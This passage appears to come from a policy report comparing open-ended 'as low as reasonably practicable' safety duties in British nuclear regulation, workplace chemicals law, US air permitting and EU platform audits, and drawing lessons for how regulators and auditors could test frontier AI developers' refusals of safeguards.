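Britain's nuclear industry makes the opposite complaint. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that ALARP sometimes worked as a "ratchet". It argued that regulators and companies had paid too much attention to "as low as" and too little to "reasonably practicable".

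One example is the target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a nuclear site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) derived it from a 1 in a million risk of death, using the linear no-threshold model. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Companies treated the target, called a "basic safety objective", as mandatory, although it was only meant to tell inspectors when to stop asking for more.

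ONR also lowered some of its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the danger had barely changed. Companies that reduced doses thus made the next target harder to meet, which gave them a good reason not to reduce doses further than necessary.

Two of the taskforce's other examples come from ONR's assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design already in use abroad. Some inspectors objected to how high it would lift spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, as good practice. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure, and some alternatives would have increased risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

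The designers also added high-efficiency air filters to two ventilation systems. According to the taskforce, these reduced emissions by only a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert, the filters would cut each exposed person's risk of fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million a year. At £2m per death avoided, that reduction is worth a penny per person a year, or £100 a year for 10,000 neighbours. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend at most £1,000 a year on the filters.

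The existing British test would have let the company refuse the filters unless they also protected workers or would help in an accident. The failure to apply the test was therefore more at fault than the test itself. The taskforce found that most ALARP assessments in the industry relied on qualitative arguments and that companies rarely analysed costs. They often thought it cheaper to add a safeguard than to argue with the regulator.

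Operators that do argue with their regulators can save a lot. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94m and nine months by persuading its regulators to accept less demanding earthquake protection for a new building. Regulators have little reason to start such arguments, because the public will blame them for an accident but not for requiring an unnecessary filter.

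The taskforce withheld the supporting evidence for its case studies so that people would speak openly, which makes its account hard for outsiders to check. It also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. In *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025), the campaign group Stop Sizewell C said that regulation was already generally proportionate, and warned that the taskforce's negative portrayal of regulators could reduce public confidence in nuclear safety.

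### The regulator's reply

ONR accepted part of the criticism. In evidence from May 2025, it acknowledged that companies' or regulators' interpretation of the duty had sometimes led to disproportionate results (ONR, 2025). It described producing safety cases as a "cottage industry" in which some suppliers profit from making them more complicated than necessary. But it also cited a 2024 survey in which 72 per cent of stakeholders agreed that it acted proportionately. The survey had 150 responses, and companies that need a regulator's approval may be reluctant to criticise it.

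The most persuasive example was Sellafield, a site in north-west England with old and dangerous stores of nuclear waste. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) admitted that both it and the site had become too bureaucratic and at times too cautious, and that the search for ideal engineering had delayed work to make the waste safe. The effort to minimise risk in each project had therefore prolonged a much larger risk to everyone nearby. Senior people from the main organisations then agreed to accept simpler solutions that were still legal, which brought some of the work forward by decades.

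In its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025), the nuclear regulator ONR agreed that companies seldom challenge its decisions, although it publishes procedures for doing so. An independent review had found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion in ONR's culture. ONR was considering how to convince companies that a challenge would not count against them.

The Nimrod safety case failed because nobody looked closely enough, while the nuclear examples involve too much scrutiny of small risks, but criticisms of both included the length of the documents. Haddon-Cave listed "bureaucratic length" among the problems with military safety cases, and the taskforce wanted nuclear ones to be shorter and more useful to the people who run the plant. A long document written to satisfy someone else can both hide a serious hazard and create work on trivial ones.

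### What the government will change

Ministers accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, at least in principle. The detailed plans in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) are more cautious on several points.

| The taskforce's recommendation | The government's response, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ministers should define tolerable risk, and risks at or below the "broadly acceptable" level should normally count as ALARP | An expert panel will consider this; legal dose limits and the linear no-threshold model stay |
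| Regulators should review their numerical targets and let companies identify good practice | ONR will publish revised guidance in December 2026 |
| The test should be what is "proportionate", and no longer "gross disproportion" | Legislation will define the test without reducing protection for workers or the public |
| Safety cases should be shorter and serve the operator | New methods should be in full use by summer 2027 |
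| The defence and decommissioning sectors should manage risk across whole programmes | The Ministry of Defence and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority will oversee this |

The first recommendation would change the duty most. The duty now applies even to risks below 1 in a million, but the taskforce would presume that an operator whose risks were that low had done enough, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The taskforce rejected a completely fixed end point, but the presumption would work like one in most cases. The panel was due to report by June 2026, and ONR was still waiting for the panel's conclusions when it opened its own consultation in July.

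The third recommendation rests on a legal dispute. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. The taskforce's replacement test would weigh the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost, and whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity. The law firm Burges Salmon had proposed substantially the same test.

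The government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate", so it may keep the term. If the new definition lets companies refuse more safeguards, protection can stay the same only if those safeguards achieved nothing. That may be true of the reactor's air filters, but it is less likely to be true of every measure affected by the bias towards safety, meaning those that cost between one and ten times the value of the harm they prevent.

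The definition could also affect other dangerous industries because it would amend rules made under the 1974 Act, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026). The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a bill to carry out the nuclear reforms, but gave few details. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, 39 Essex Chambers expects that risks which would now stop a licence application may become acceptable.

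Ministers also plan to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth, which ONR has said it can't weigh at present. This is reasonable in one respect, since delaying a reactor may keep a polluting gas plant running for longer. But it would also let a regulator excuse a risk because the activity is useful to the country, and AI developers would be quick to make the same argument. On 1 August 2026, responsibility for ONR was due to move from the work and pensions department to the energy department, which promotes nuclear power (ONR (2026)). The taskforce had reported concerns that such a move could weaken the regulator's independence, but made no recommendation.

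The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* goes much further and calls for Britain to scrap ALARP. It blames regulation for most of the cost of Hinkley Point C, which had about 7,000 design changes, and notes that France and Finland built the same kind of reactor for much less. But both projects finished more than a decade late under regulators that do not use the British test, so ALARP can explain only part of the problem. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition* suggests licensing one design once and building a series of identical plants. That would save money without changing how much safety the law requires.

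## Did the duty bite in workplace chemicals and air pollution?

In Britain, the open-ended duty to reduce workers' exposure to dangerous chemicals probably made little difference in small firms, because hardly any of their managers knew about it. American air regulators were supposed to set permit limits as strict as each plant could achieve, but in the 1980s they often required only the federal minimum. They then required companies to start from the strictest control available. The only one of these three kinds of law with a measured effect on pollution is the requirement in some American states that factories plan reductions, though not that they carry them out. Factories under this requirement cut their toxic releases by more than others did.

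### Two kinds of limit for British employers

The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations (COSHH), which came into force in 1989, used two kinds of limit on the amount of a substance in workplace air. An employer who met an "occupational exposure standard" did not have to reduce exposure any further. An employer subject to a "maximum exposure limit" had to stay below it and also had an open-ended duty to reduce exposure further, as far as was reasonably practicable. Maximum exposure limits were mainly for substances with serious effects and no identifiable safe level, which is usual for chemicals that cause cancer or asthma.

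HSE hired a market research firm to find out whether employers understood these duties. The firm telephoned the managers responsible for safety at 1,000 workplaces, 400 that made some use of chemicals and 600 that used them every day. Most had ten employees or fewer. *Industry's Perception and Use of Occupational Exposure Limits* (Topping, Williams and Devine, 1998) reported that only 5 of the 400 managers at workplaces with some use of chemicals could explain how the two duties differed, and that about two-thirds of the 400 could not name any law on working with chemicals.

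Many managers said they knew what an exposure limit was, so the interviewers tested them. They read out ten statements, two of them made up, and asked the managers to rate from 1 to 10 how well each described an exposure limit. In the group of 400, managers gave 7.3 to the correct statement that it was a legal limit and 7.6 to the made-up statement that it identified a level at which there might be casualties.

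Only 16 per cent of the firms contacted took part, and managers who knew nothing about the subject were probably more likely to refuse. Understanding across all the firms contacted may therefore have been even worse.

Most of these managers said they took steps to protect their workers' health. But they relied heavily on masks and other protective equipment, and rarely considered replacing a dangerous substance with a safer one, though the regulations put substitution first. Only a tenth of the smallest workplaces measured what was in the air. Without a measurement, an employer can't tell whether exposure is above the limit, let alone whether it could reasonably be lower. The survey did not examine the workplaces, so it can't show how much of these substances workers were breathing in.

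The duty may have had more effect on firms that followed the rules closely. The Health and Safety Commission's *Discussion document on Occupational Exposure Limits (OEL) framework* (2002) cites some evidence that firms improved their controls when they heard that a maximum exposure limit was coming. HSE, whose policy the Commission then set, also found that its inspectors were more likely to act where clear guidance on good practice existed, and it tended to write that guidance for substances with maximum limits. The duty therefore had some indirect effect by leading the regulator to explain what employers should do.

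About 350 of the ordinary limits, called exposure standards, were unchanged from an American list of 1980, and the government's advisers had never checked them against the government's own criteria. The American body that drew up the list had advised keeping concentrations as low as practical. Yet many people assumed that an exposure standard marked a safe level, partly because the law had dropped the open-ended duty for these substances and no longer required anyone to go below the standard.

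### The 2005 reform

Britain replaced both kinds of limit with a single "workplace exposure limit" on 6 April 2005. The numbers stayed the same, according to the law firm Thompsons' *Workplace Exposure Limit*, but employers also had to apply eight principles of good practice. Brightmine's *New COSHH Regulations approved by HSC* says the main reason was the need for a simpler system that small firms could follow.

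In its *Proposals to introduce a new occupational exposure limits (OEL) framework* (2003), the commission promised that "HSE will do all the hard work for employers". Employers would look up a task and a substance in COSHH Essentials, a free guide that would describe the controls to use. If they followed its advice, they should end up below the limit without having to measure the air.

The reform narrowed the open-ended duty. The commission's advisers had considered whether linking every limit to good practice would in effect oblige employers to keep reducing exposure to every substance, and said they did not intend this. HSE would not normally expect better controls than its guidance described, and the aim was to eliminate bad practice without pushing firms into "gold plating". The explicit duty to reduce exposure as low as reasonably practicable still applies to substances that cause cancer,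 genetic damage or asthma, as HSE's *EH40/2005 Workplace exposure limits* confirmed in February 2026.

For most other chemicals, the regulator now decides in advance how much control is enough. This suits a small garage, which has nobody qualified to decide, but controls improve only when the regulator updates its advice. Before the reform, the commission could set only 10 to 20 limits a year, and about 30,000 substances were on sale in Europe in quantities above a tonne. At 20 a year, covering them all would have taken 1,500 years. General guidance on each type of task covers far more substances, but less precisely.

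Frontier AI developers employ specialists in risk, so they cannot plausibly plead ignorance. They resemble the large chemical companies, which had no trouble understanding COSHH. The British experience is more relevant to the thousands of smaller businesses that build products on the developers' models.

### Carcinogens in European workplaces

European law is stricter about substances that cause cancer. An employer who can't replace one must use it in a closed system if that is technically possible. Otherwise the employer must reduce exposure to "as low a level as is technically possible", even if the workplace already meets a binding limit. The wording doesn't mention cost, although Britain implemented this requirement in COSHH as a duty to do what is reasonably practicable. The *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* traces the law to a 1990 directive and describes that directive's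 2004 successor as still the main European law on the subject.

A large French survey suggests that many employers do much less than this. *Collective Protection Measures for Occupational Exposure to Carcinogenic Chemicals in France* (Havet and Penot, 2022) used 2017 reports by 1,243 workplace doctors on 26,500 employees. About one employee in ten had worked with at least one of 25 carcinogens in the week the doctors asked about. Some had worked with several, so there were 4,196 exposures when each worker's substances were counted separately.

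| Protection for everyone in the work area | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| General ventilation, which only dilutes the substance | 25.5% |
| Extraction at the source | 14.5% |
| Isolation chamber | 2.3% |
| Other | about 4% |
| Not recorded | 18% |

Of the recorded cases, 43 per cent had no protection of this kind. Hardly any employer used an isolation chamber, the closest match to the closed system that the directive puts first. Some carcinogens, such as diesel exhaust, are hard to enclose, and some exposures were brief. Even so, it is difficult to believe that nothing more was technically possible in over a third of cases.

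Binding limits may have helped. After allowing for differences between jobs and companies, Havet and Penot found that the odds of having controls at the source were about 1.4 times as high for substances with a binding limit. But a limit made no clear difference to whether workers had any collective protection. Protection was also better where occupational safety officers had intervened during the previous year, and worse in firms with fewer than ten employees. These are correlations, and regulators may set limits first for substances that employers already take seriously. The doctors recorded equipment, not how much each worker inhaled, so we can't tell from the survey how far below the limits employers kept exposure.

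### How American air permits fell back to the minimum

The Clean Air Act requires companies to use the "best available control technology" when they build or expand a major source of pollution in an area where the air is clean. The permitting authority, often a state agency, sets an emission limit for each plant. The limit must reflect the greatest reduction the plant can achieve, taking into account energy, environmental and economic impacts. It can't be weaker than the federal standard for new plants of the same type, if there is one, and it must be stricter if the plant can achieve more.

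Under guidelines from 1978, a company proposed a level of pollution control and then explained why each stricter option would be unreasonable. In 1986, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) task force reviewed several years of permits and found that this "bottom-up" method was often failing. In many cases the company proposed a limit at or near the federal minimum, with little or no discussion of anything stricter, and states typically accepted the proposal with little or no analysis of their own (Calcagni, 1989, *Transmittal of Background Statement on "Top-Down" Best Available Control Technology (BACT)*).

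The open-ended duty became a limit, although the statute did not change. J. Craig Potter, who ran the agency's air programme, wrote in *Improving New Source Review (NSR) Implementation* (1987) that the alternatives in companies' analyses, if they presented any, were often badly documented or "biased to achieve the decision the applicant desires".

### Starting from the strictest control

Potter's memo told EPA's regional offices to reverse the order, and to press states to do the same. In a draft manual, EPA (1990) sets out the "top-down" method in five steps:

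1. List every available control, including those used abroad or in similar industries.
2. Remove any that would not work at this plant, and give the engineering reasons.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they would remove.
4. Consider the most effective one first. Adopt it, or document why its energy, environmental or economic costs rule it out here, then consider the next.
5. The most effective control that remains is the best available one.

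Suppose a new boiler would emit 1,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without controls, and a company has three ways to reduce this. All the figures are invented.

| Control | Tons removed a year | Yearly cost | Average cost per ton | Cost of each extra ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | $3.8m | $4,000 | $22,000 |
| B | 900 | $2.7m | $3,000 | $6,500 |
| C, the federal minimum | 700 | $1.4m | $2,000 | – |

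The last column compares each control with the one below it. Control A costs $1.1m more than B and removes 50 more tons, so each extra ton costs $22,000. Suppose similar plants have recently had to pay up to $5,000 a ton on average, and up to $10,000 for each extra ton. The company then has a good argument against A but not against B. Under the old method, it would probably have proposed C, and the boiler would have emitted 200 more tons a year.

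The permitting agency can consider a control at a lower level of removal instead of rejecting it outright. EPA gives the example of a scrubber that is too expensive when it removes 98 per cent of a pollutant but may be affordable at 90 to 95 per cent.

The cost test compares the company's costs with what others have paid to control the same pollutant, so nobody has to put a value on the harm from a ton of pollution. A company generally can't plead that it is short of money, because EPA regards pollution control as an ordinary cost of doing business. A regulator of frontier AI could apply a similar test to safeguards without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, the figure that made the British calculation so uncertain.

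The top-down method also makes refusing a control more work than accepting it. A company that chooses the top control doesn't have to give cost details for the others. If it refuses, it has to document its reasons for the public record and then analyse the next control. This is a sensible way to discourage weak proposals, but it could also lead a company to buy an expensive control that achieves little. Britain's nuclear taskforce similarly described companies that added safeguards because it was cheaper than arguing with the regulator.

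EPA was inconsistent about how much the method changed existing practice. Potter wrote that it "shifts the burden of proof to the applicant". After critics objected, Calcagni's staff denied any radical shift, saying companies had always had to explain why they rejected stricter controls. The permitting agency still makes the final decision under either description. *A Critical Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Standards* (Wilson, Martin and Friedland, 1990) examines the policy from a legal point of view.

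The method has one large gap, which is that EPA has not normally required a company to consider building a different kind of plant. A company applying to build a coal-fired power station doesn't have to explain why it isn't building a cleaner gas-fired one, though states may ask it to.

### A public record of past decisions

EPA keeps a database of the controls and emission limits in past permits, now called the RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse after the three legal standards it covers. Companies are expected to search it when they draw up their list of controls. If a similar plant already has a lower limit, the agency presumes the applicant can meet it too, unless the applicant shows a relevant difference between the plants. A company therefore can't reject a control just by calling it too costly when its competitors are paying for it.

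The database also links the rules for clean areas to those for polluted ones. In areas that fail air quality standards, a major new plant must meet the "lowest achievable emission rate" regardless of cost. This is the strictest limit in any state's plan or the lowest rate any similar plant has achieved, whichever is lower. Once a plant in a polluted area has had to install an expensive control, that control normally goes to the top of the list for plants everywhere else. The strict rule in polluted areas therefore stops the industry from keeping the benchmark low by avoiding new technology.

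A limit in a permit may be weak evidence that plants can meet it, because some companies receive permits for plants they never build. EPA lets applicants disregard a limit if they can show that no operating plant has met it. EPA also excludes technology still at the pilot stage, so the method spreads existing controls better than it encourages new ones.

It is much less clear whether permits became stricter after 1987 than why EPA changed the method. Calcagni's statement, written 18 months later, describes the old failures in detail but does not compare permits before and after the change. Potter had already reported, without giving figures, that many agencies were using the method successfully. Industry opposition is weak evidence that companies expected the method to cost them something. In *Options for Addressing EPA's Best Available Control Technology Top-Down Policy*, the gas pipeline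 association INGAA looked for ways to challenge the policy or soften its effect on pipeline engines, and noted that EPA had adopted it without public comment.

A fair test would compare the gap between permit requirements and the federal minimum before and after the change, for plants of the same type. Even then, cheaper equipment could explain part of any improvement. This lack of evidence is common. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* found that claims about the merits of different types of regulation too often rested on anecdotes.

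### Factories that only had to plan

In the 1990s, fourteen American states took a lighter approach. They required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing pollution, but didn't set a level the factories had to reach. A factory could comply by writing a good plan and never carrying it out.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether these laws worked anyway. Only some states had adopted them, so the study could compare changes at factories under a planning law with changes at factories elsewhere. It used reports that just over 31,000 manufacturing plants had filed with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register of toxic chemical releases.

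Plants under the planning laws cut their total releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to use less of a toxic chemical. Stavins and Miller (2004), who led the Harvard project that produced the study, described the effect as measurable and positive in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*. Their summary doesn't give the effect's size or duration. Duration matters because a factory will probably find the cheapest savings in its first plan, and its later plans may just repeat the first.

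The result is encouraging because it suggests that requiring a company only to look for reductions can lead it to make some. But states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, such as giving factories more technical help or having more active environmental groups. Comparing changes over time accounts for permanent differences between states, but not for other policies that began at about the same time.

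The data can overstate reductions because a factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds. A factory uses 10,500 pounds and releases 2,000, then cuts its use to 9,900 and its releases to 1,900. Its releases have fallen by only 100 pounds, but the register records a fall of 2,000 because the factory no longer reports the chemical. A companion paper from the same project estimated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. It could also have inflated Bennear's result, if planning laws gave factories an extra reason to get below the threshold.

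A later study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found that companies responded to fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. An earlier version, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, warned that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. A company's reported releases may rise because its reports have become more accurate.

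These findings complicate the case for planning laws. Stavins and Miller's project also produced a model in which such laws are most cost-effective when companies differ a lot and the risk is uncertain and hard to measure, conditions that fit frontier AI well. But when a risk is hard to measure, it is also hard to tell whether a company has carried out its plan or only written one. Coglianese and Nash reasonably conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such approaches can produce real improvements, but not large or reliable enough ones to justify making them the main form of regulation.

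### What worked in all three

The duties had the most effect when someone outside the company could point to a specific measure or number. A company told only to do what is reasonable can claim that it has, but the claim is harder to make when a competitor has installed a specific control that the company lacks. British inspectors acted more readily where HSE had published guidance, and American factories responded to penalties where regulators could check their releases. The top-down method applies the same idea to permits by presenting each applicant with controls that other plants already use.

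The two American designs also made companies look for options before deciding what to do. The small British firms made no comparable search. Their managers mostly relied on common sense and seldom thought of using a safer substance.

A regulator could combine these features for frontier AI by requiring each developer to start from the strictest safeguards any developer uses and to justify publicly each one it declined to adopt. But air regulators can compare a new plant with many others like it, whereas there are only a few frontier developers. If all of them refused the same safeguard, none would have to adopt it or justify declining it. The rule for polluted areas solves that problem by forcing some plants to go further whatever the cost, but no law yet does the same for AI.

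## How can an inspector or auditor test a claim that nothing more was worth doing?

An inspector can test this claim by picking a safety measure the company rejected and redoing the decision with better figures. British nuclear inspectors have detailed guidance for doing so. Auditors of Europe's largest online platforms have a similar job, but most have only checked that the company documented its decisions, and some have declined to judge the most contested ones. The European Commission has learned more by testing the platforms itself.

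### What British inspectors check

When a company refuses a measure, there is nothing to look at on site, so an inspector needs to see the company's reasoning in order to challenge it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* says that operators of the most dangerous chemical sites must include this reasoning in their safety report. Rushton and Finch, in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, write that this requirement adds little to the duties at comparable sites, except that the operator has to share its reasoning with the regulator.

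An inspector who follows British regulators' guidance will make roughly seven checks, though the regulators don't prescribe a fixed sequence. Most of what follows comes from ONR's guide for its own staff.

The inspector starts with relevant good practice. ONR ranks sources of good practice by how much weight a court would probably give them: approved codes of practice, then regulators' guidance, then other written standards, then unwritten industry practice. It compares old plants with modern standards, and discourages operators from mixing several standards when one covers all of the work. A token claim may rest on an outdated standard, or on the easiest parts of several standards.

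Next, the inspector asks for the options record. ONR recommends that a team choose the factors for comparing options before it evaluates any of them. Signs of a token record are factors that fit the chosen design suspiciously well and alternatives that nobody would have built. Text copied from an earlier safety case is another. ONR lets a company that builds several identical reactors reuse its arguments, but only if the risks are low and the company takes account of what it has learned since. AI developers have less excuse for copying, because each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

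The inspector then tests the costs and benefits, for which HSE provides a checklist. Inflated costs and a conveniently short remaining life are both signs of a token claim. An operator might argue that an upgrade isn't worthwhile because the plant will soon close. ONR may accept this only if the closing date is irrevocable and usually no more than ten years away. The oil platform operator who kept putting off a new fire pump would fail that test.

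Many of these figures are uncertain, so the inspector varies them to see whether the decision changes. A refusal to do more is fairly robust if only a tenfold error would reverse it, but the operator needs a better argument if a 20 per cent error would. A token claim often gives a single value for each input and a result that only narrowly favours doing nothing more.

An inspector or auditor can find options missing from the record by looking at similar operators. An operator that calls a measure impracticable when most of its competitors use it has to explain why its case is different. If only one competitor uses the measure, it is possible but not necessarily required by law.

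The inspector also has to confirm that the measures the operator adopted exist and work, since the case for refusing others often depends on them. The train that crashed at Southall had automatic protection, but it was switched off. ONR tells inspectors to check a sample, with more effort where the risk is greater. If engineers on site remember proposing a safeguard that the record doesn't mention, the inspector should ask who took it out.

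The last step is to set a date for review, because the duty is continuous and a measure that is too expensive now may be cheap in two years. An inspector can tell an honest refusal from a token one by checking whether the developer has stated what would reopen the question, such as a fall in price.

These checks still rely heavily on the inspector's judgement. HSE wrote its principles to make decisions more consistent, but it doesn't intend them to replace professional judgement in particular cases. Two competent inspectors could therefore disagree about the same refusal.

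### An options record for an invented model

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help people make biological weapons. The developer estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that the model will lead to an attack that kills 10,000 people. If avoiding a death is valued at £2m and the disproportion factor is 10, the developer must pay up to £1m a year for each 1% of this risk that a safeguard removes. The developer's options record has four entries.

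| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Share of original risk removed | Decision | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second filter on the model's answers | £3m | 30% | Adopt | Cheap and effective |
| Identity checks for users who ask about advanced biology | £12m | 25% | Adopt | Worth losing some customers |
| Staff review of every flagged conversation | £60m | 5% | Refuse | A six-week trial found little that the filters had missed. Staff will review a 1% sample, and we will reconsider if they find more than five serious cases a month |
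| Removal of dangerous material from the training data | £90m | 10% | Refuse | Cost of retraining is grossly disproportionate |

Both refusals look sound at first. The developer has to spend only up to £1m for each percentage point of risk removed, while staff review costs £12m per point and cleaning the training data costs £9m.

The auditor begins with staff review and asks for the trial results and wage estimates, which support the entry. If the true probability of an attack were ten times higher, the developer would have to spend up to £50m on this safeguard, which costs more than that. If the probability were a hundred times higher, the decision would be reversed, and nobody can rule out an error that large. But the developer has adopted a cheaper partial version and said what would change its decision, so the auditor accepts the refusal until the next review.

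The entry on training data has no supporting evidence. The file history shows that someone added it two days after the release, while the other three entries date from months before the release. The auditor also knows that removing such material is possible, because Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks.

The auditor therefore asks how the developer arrived at £90m. Of this, £84m is the cost of a complete training run. The developer trains a new model every year and will start the next one in four months, so it will spend that money anyway. Cleaning the data for the next run would cost £4m, and checking that the new model still helped legitimate biologists would cost £2m. The true cost of the safeguard is £6m a year, or £0.6m for each percentage point, so the developer should adopt it.

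This is the same kind of inflation as in ONR's shutdown example. The developer was entitled to refuse to retrain the current model, but it failed the test because it never considered cleaning the data for the next one. The four-month wait does not excuse this, since ONR accepts that an operator may start with a quick, simple measure and complete a fuller one later.

The developer might reply that the auditor has overestimated the benefit. Its refusal would be justified if the chance of an attack were below about 1 in 3,300, or if cleaning the data removed less than 6 per cent of the risk. Either is possible. But the developer has already agreed to pay £0.48m per percentage point for identity checks, so it can hardly call £0.6m per point grossly disproportionate. The auditor can make this comparison even when nobody trusts the estimated probability of an attack, because the same probability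 applies to both safeguards. The comparison still depends on how much risk each safeguard removes.

A safeguard that the developer left out of the record would be harder to find. The auditor could interview engineers privately, read rejected project proposals, and ask what would have prevented each safety incident.

### How platform auditors defined the standard

The closest precedent for technology companies is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal products or harm to children. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, with particular attention to their effects on fundamental rights such as free expression, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic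 risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. Under Article 37, an independent auditor must check compliance every year.

Article 35 resembles an open-ended duty because it sets no level at which a company may stop reducing risk. It now also covers a frontier AI developer's product, ChatGPT. *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes these duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function.

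An auditor has to decide what "reasonable" requires before judging whether a company has done it. Most auditors avoided that decision in the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which 19 services published in late 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, used the text of the law as its standard. Where Facebook had defined a term, EY added "Management's definition" to that standard. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as handling them within 72 hours.

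Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. Holznagel found no case where EY rejected one of Facebook's definitions. This leaves Meta largely in charge of its own standard, as Norwegian offshore operators were.

EY also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, explaining that algorithms may not always work as intended. Holznagel points out that this possibility is a reason to examine them. Recommendation algorithms are among the main sources of the risks Article 35 covers, so an auditor who doesn't assess them can't say much about whether the company has done enough.

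### What the auditors concluded

In the first round of DSA audits, only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative opinion on its systemic risk duties, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Auditors declined to judge four other services and were mostly positive about the rest. Their recommendations usually concerned procedure. Booking.com's and Google Search's auditors, for instance, wanted clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any past feature should have had one.

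KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits and gives the most detailed count of audit opinions on the main duty in Article 35. KPMG is not a neutral observer, because it audits some of these platforms itself.

| Opinion on Article 35(1) | Share of services | Number of services |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30% | 7 |
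| Positive with comments | 43% | 10 |
| Negative | 9% | 2 |
| Unable to conclude | 17% | 4 |

Nearly three-quarters of the services passed, but KPMG found important gaps in how companies linked their safety measures to measurable controls and documented their reasons. A company that can't quantify what its existing measures achieve has little basis for claiming that another would add too little to be worthwhile.

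Across all the duties in the Act, negative opinions fell from 11 per cent in the first round to 6 per cent in the second. Companies may have improved, but changing auditors can also improve a company's results. X replaced its critical auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO, and KPMG found no negative opinions on individual duties in BDO's report.

The third round of Digital Services Act risk reports began appearing around December 1, 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that several companies, including Meta and TikTok, have changed how they score risks. That makes it harder to tell whether any risk has fallen.

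### Declining to judge

Many auditors won't judge a duty while the Commission is investigating the company for breaching it. In the first round of audits, EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main duty in Article 35. EY argued that the Commission might have significant evidence that EY had not seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends this approach. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

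Holznagel sees no basis in the Act for the practice, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor could give an opinion on the available evidence and state what was missing. FTI gave opinions on X despite an open investigation, so it was possible to do so.

Albert reports that the Commission had not formally addressed the practice by December 2025. The practice continued in the third round. Scott and Jahangir report that KPMG did not judge TikTok's measures to protect children, and that Deloitte excluded seven potential risks at the online shop Shein. The public therefore gets no independent opinion on the matters where the regulator suspects a breach.

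### Auditors paid by the company

Platforms choose and pay their own auditors. The Act tries to protect the auditors' independence by banning conflicts of interest, requiring technical expertise and restricting long relationships with the same platform (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). But an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

A company can reject a critical auditor's recommendations and then hire another auditor, as X did. Its auditor, FTI, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but did not produce it. It refused to follow FTI's recommendations, saying that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with them. X then hired BDO, which gave no conclusions on the matters under investigation.

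Whether a company pays its auditor may matter less than whether it can replace the auditor. British nuclear operators pay most of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's costs, but they can't dismiss an inspector they dislike. A regulator could assign auditors to companies and charge the companies for the audits, or require companies to get its consent before changing auditors. Finding enough experts who don't already work for the industry would be difficult, especially in AI.

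Auditors chosen by the company can still be critical. FTI also audits Pornhub, and its latest report there comes closest of these audits to testing a refused measure. Pornhub had again refused to check the age of all its users, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, Scott and Jahangir report. AI developers make a similar argument when they say that a safeguard would only send attackers to a competitor's model. But FTI's first negative rating did not persuade Pornhub to adopt the checks, so an audit like this probably needs a regulator's backing.

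### Auditing the process or the outcome

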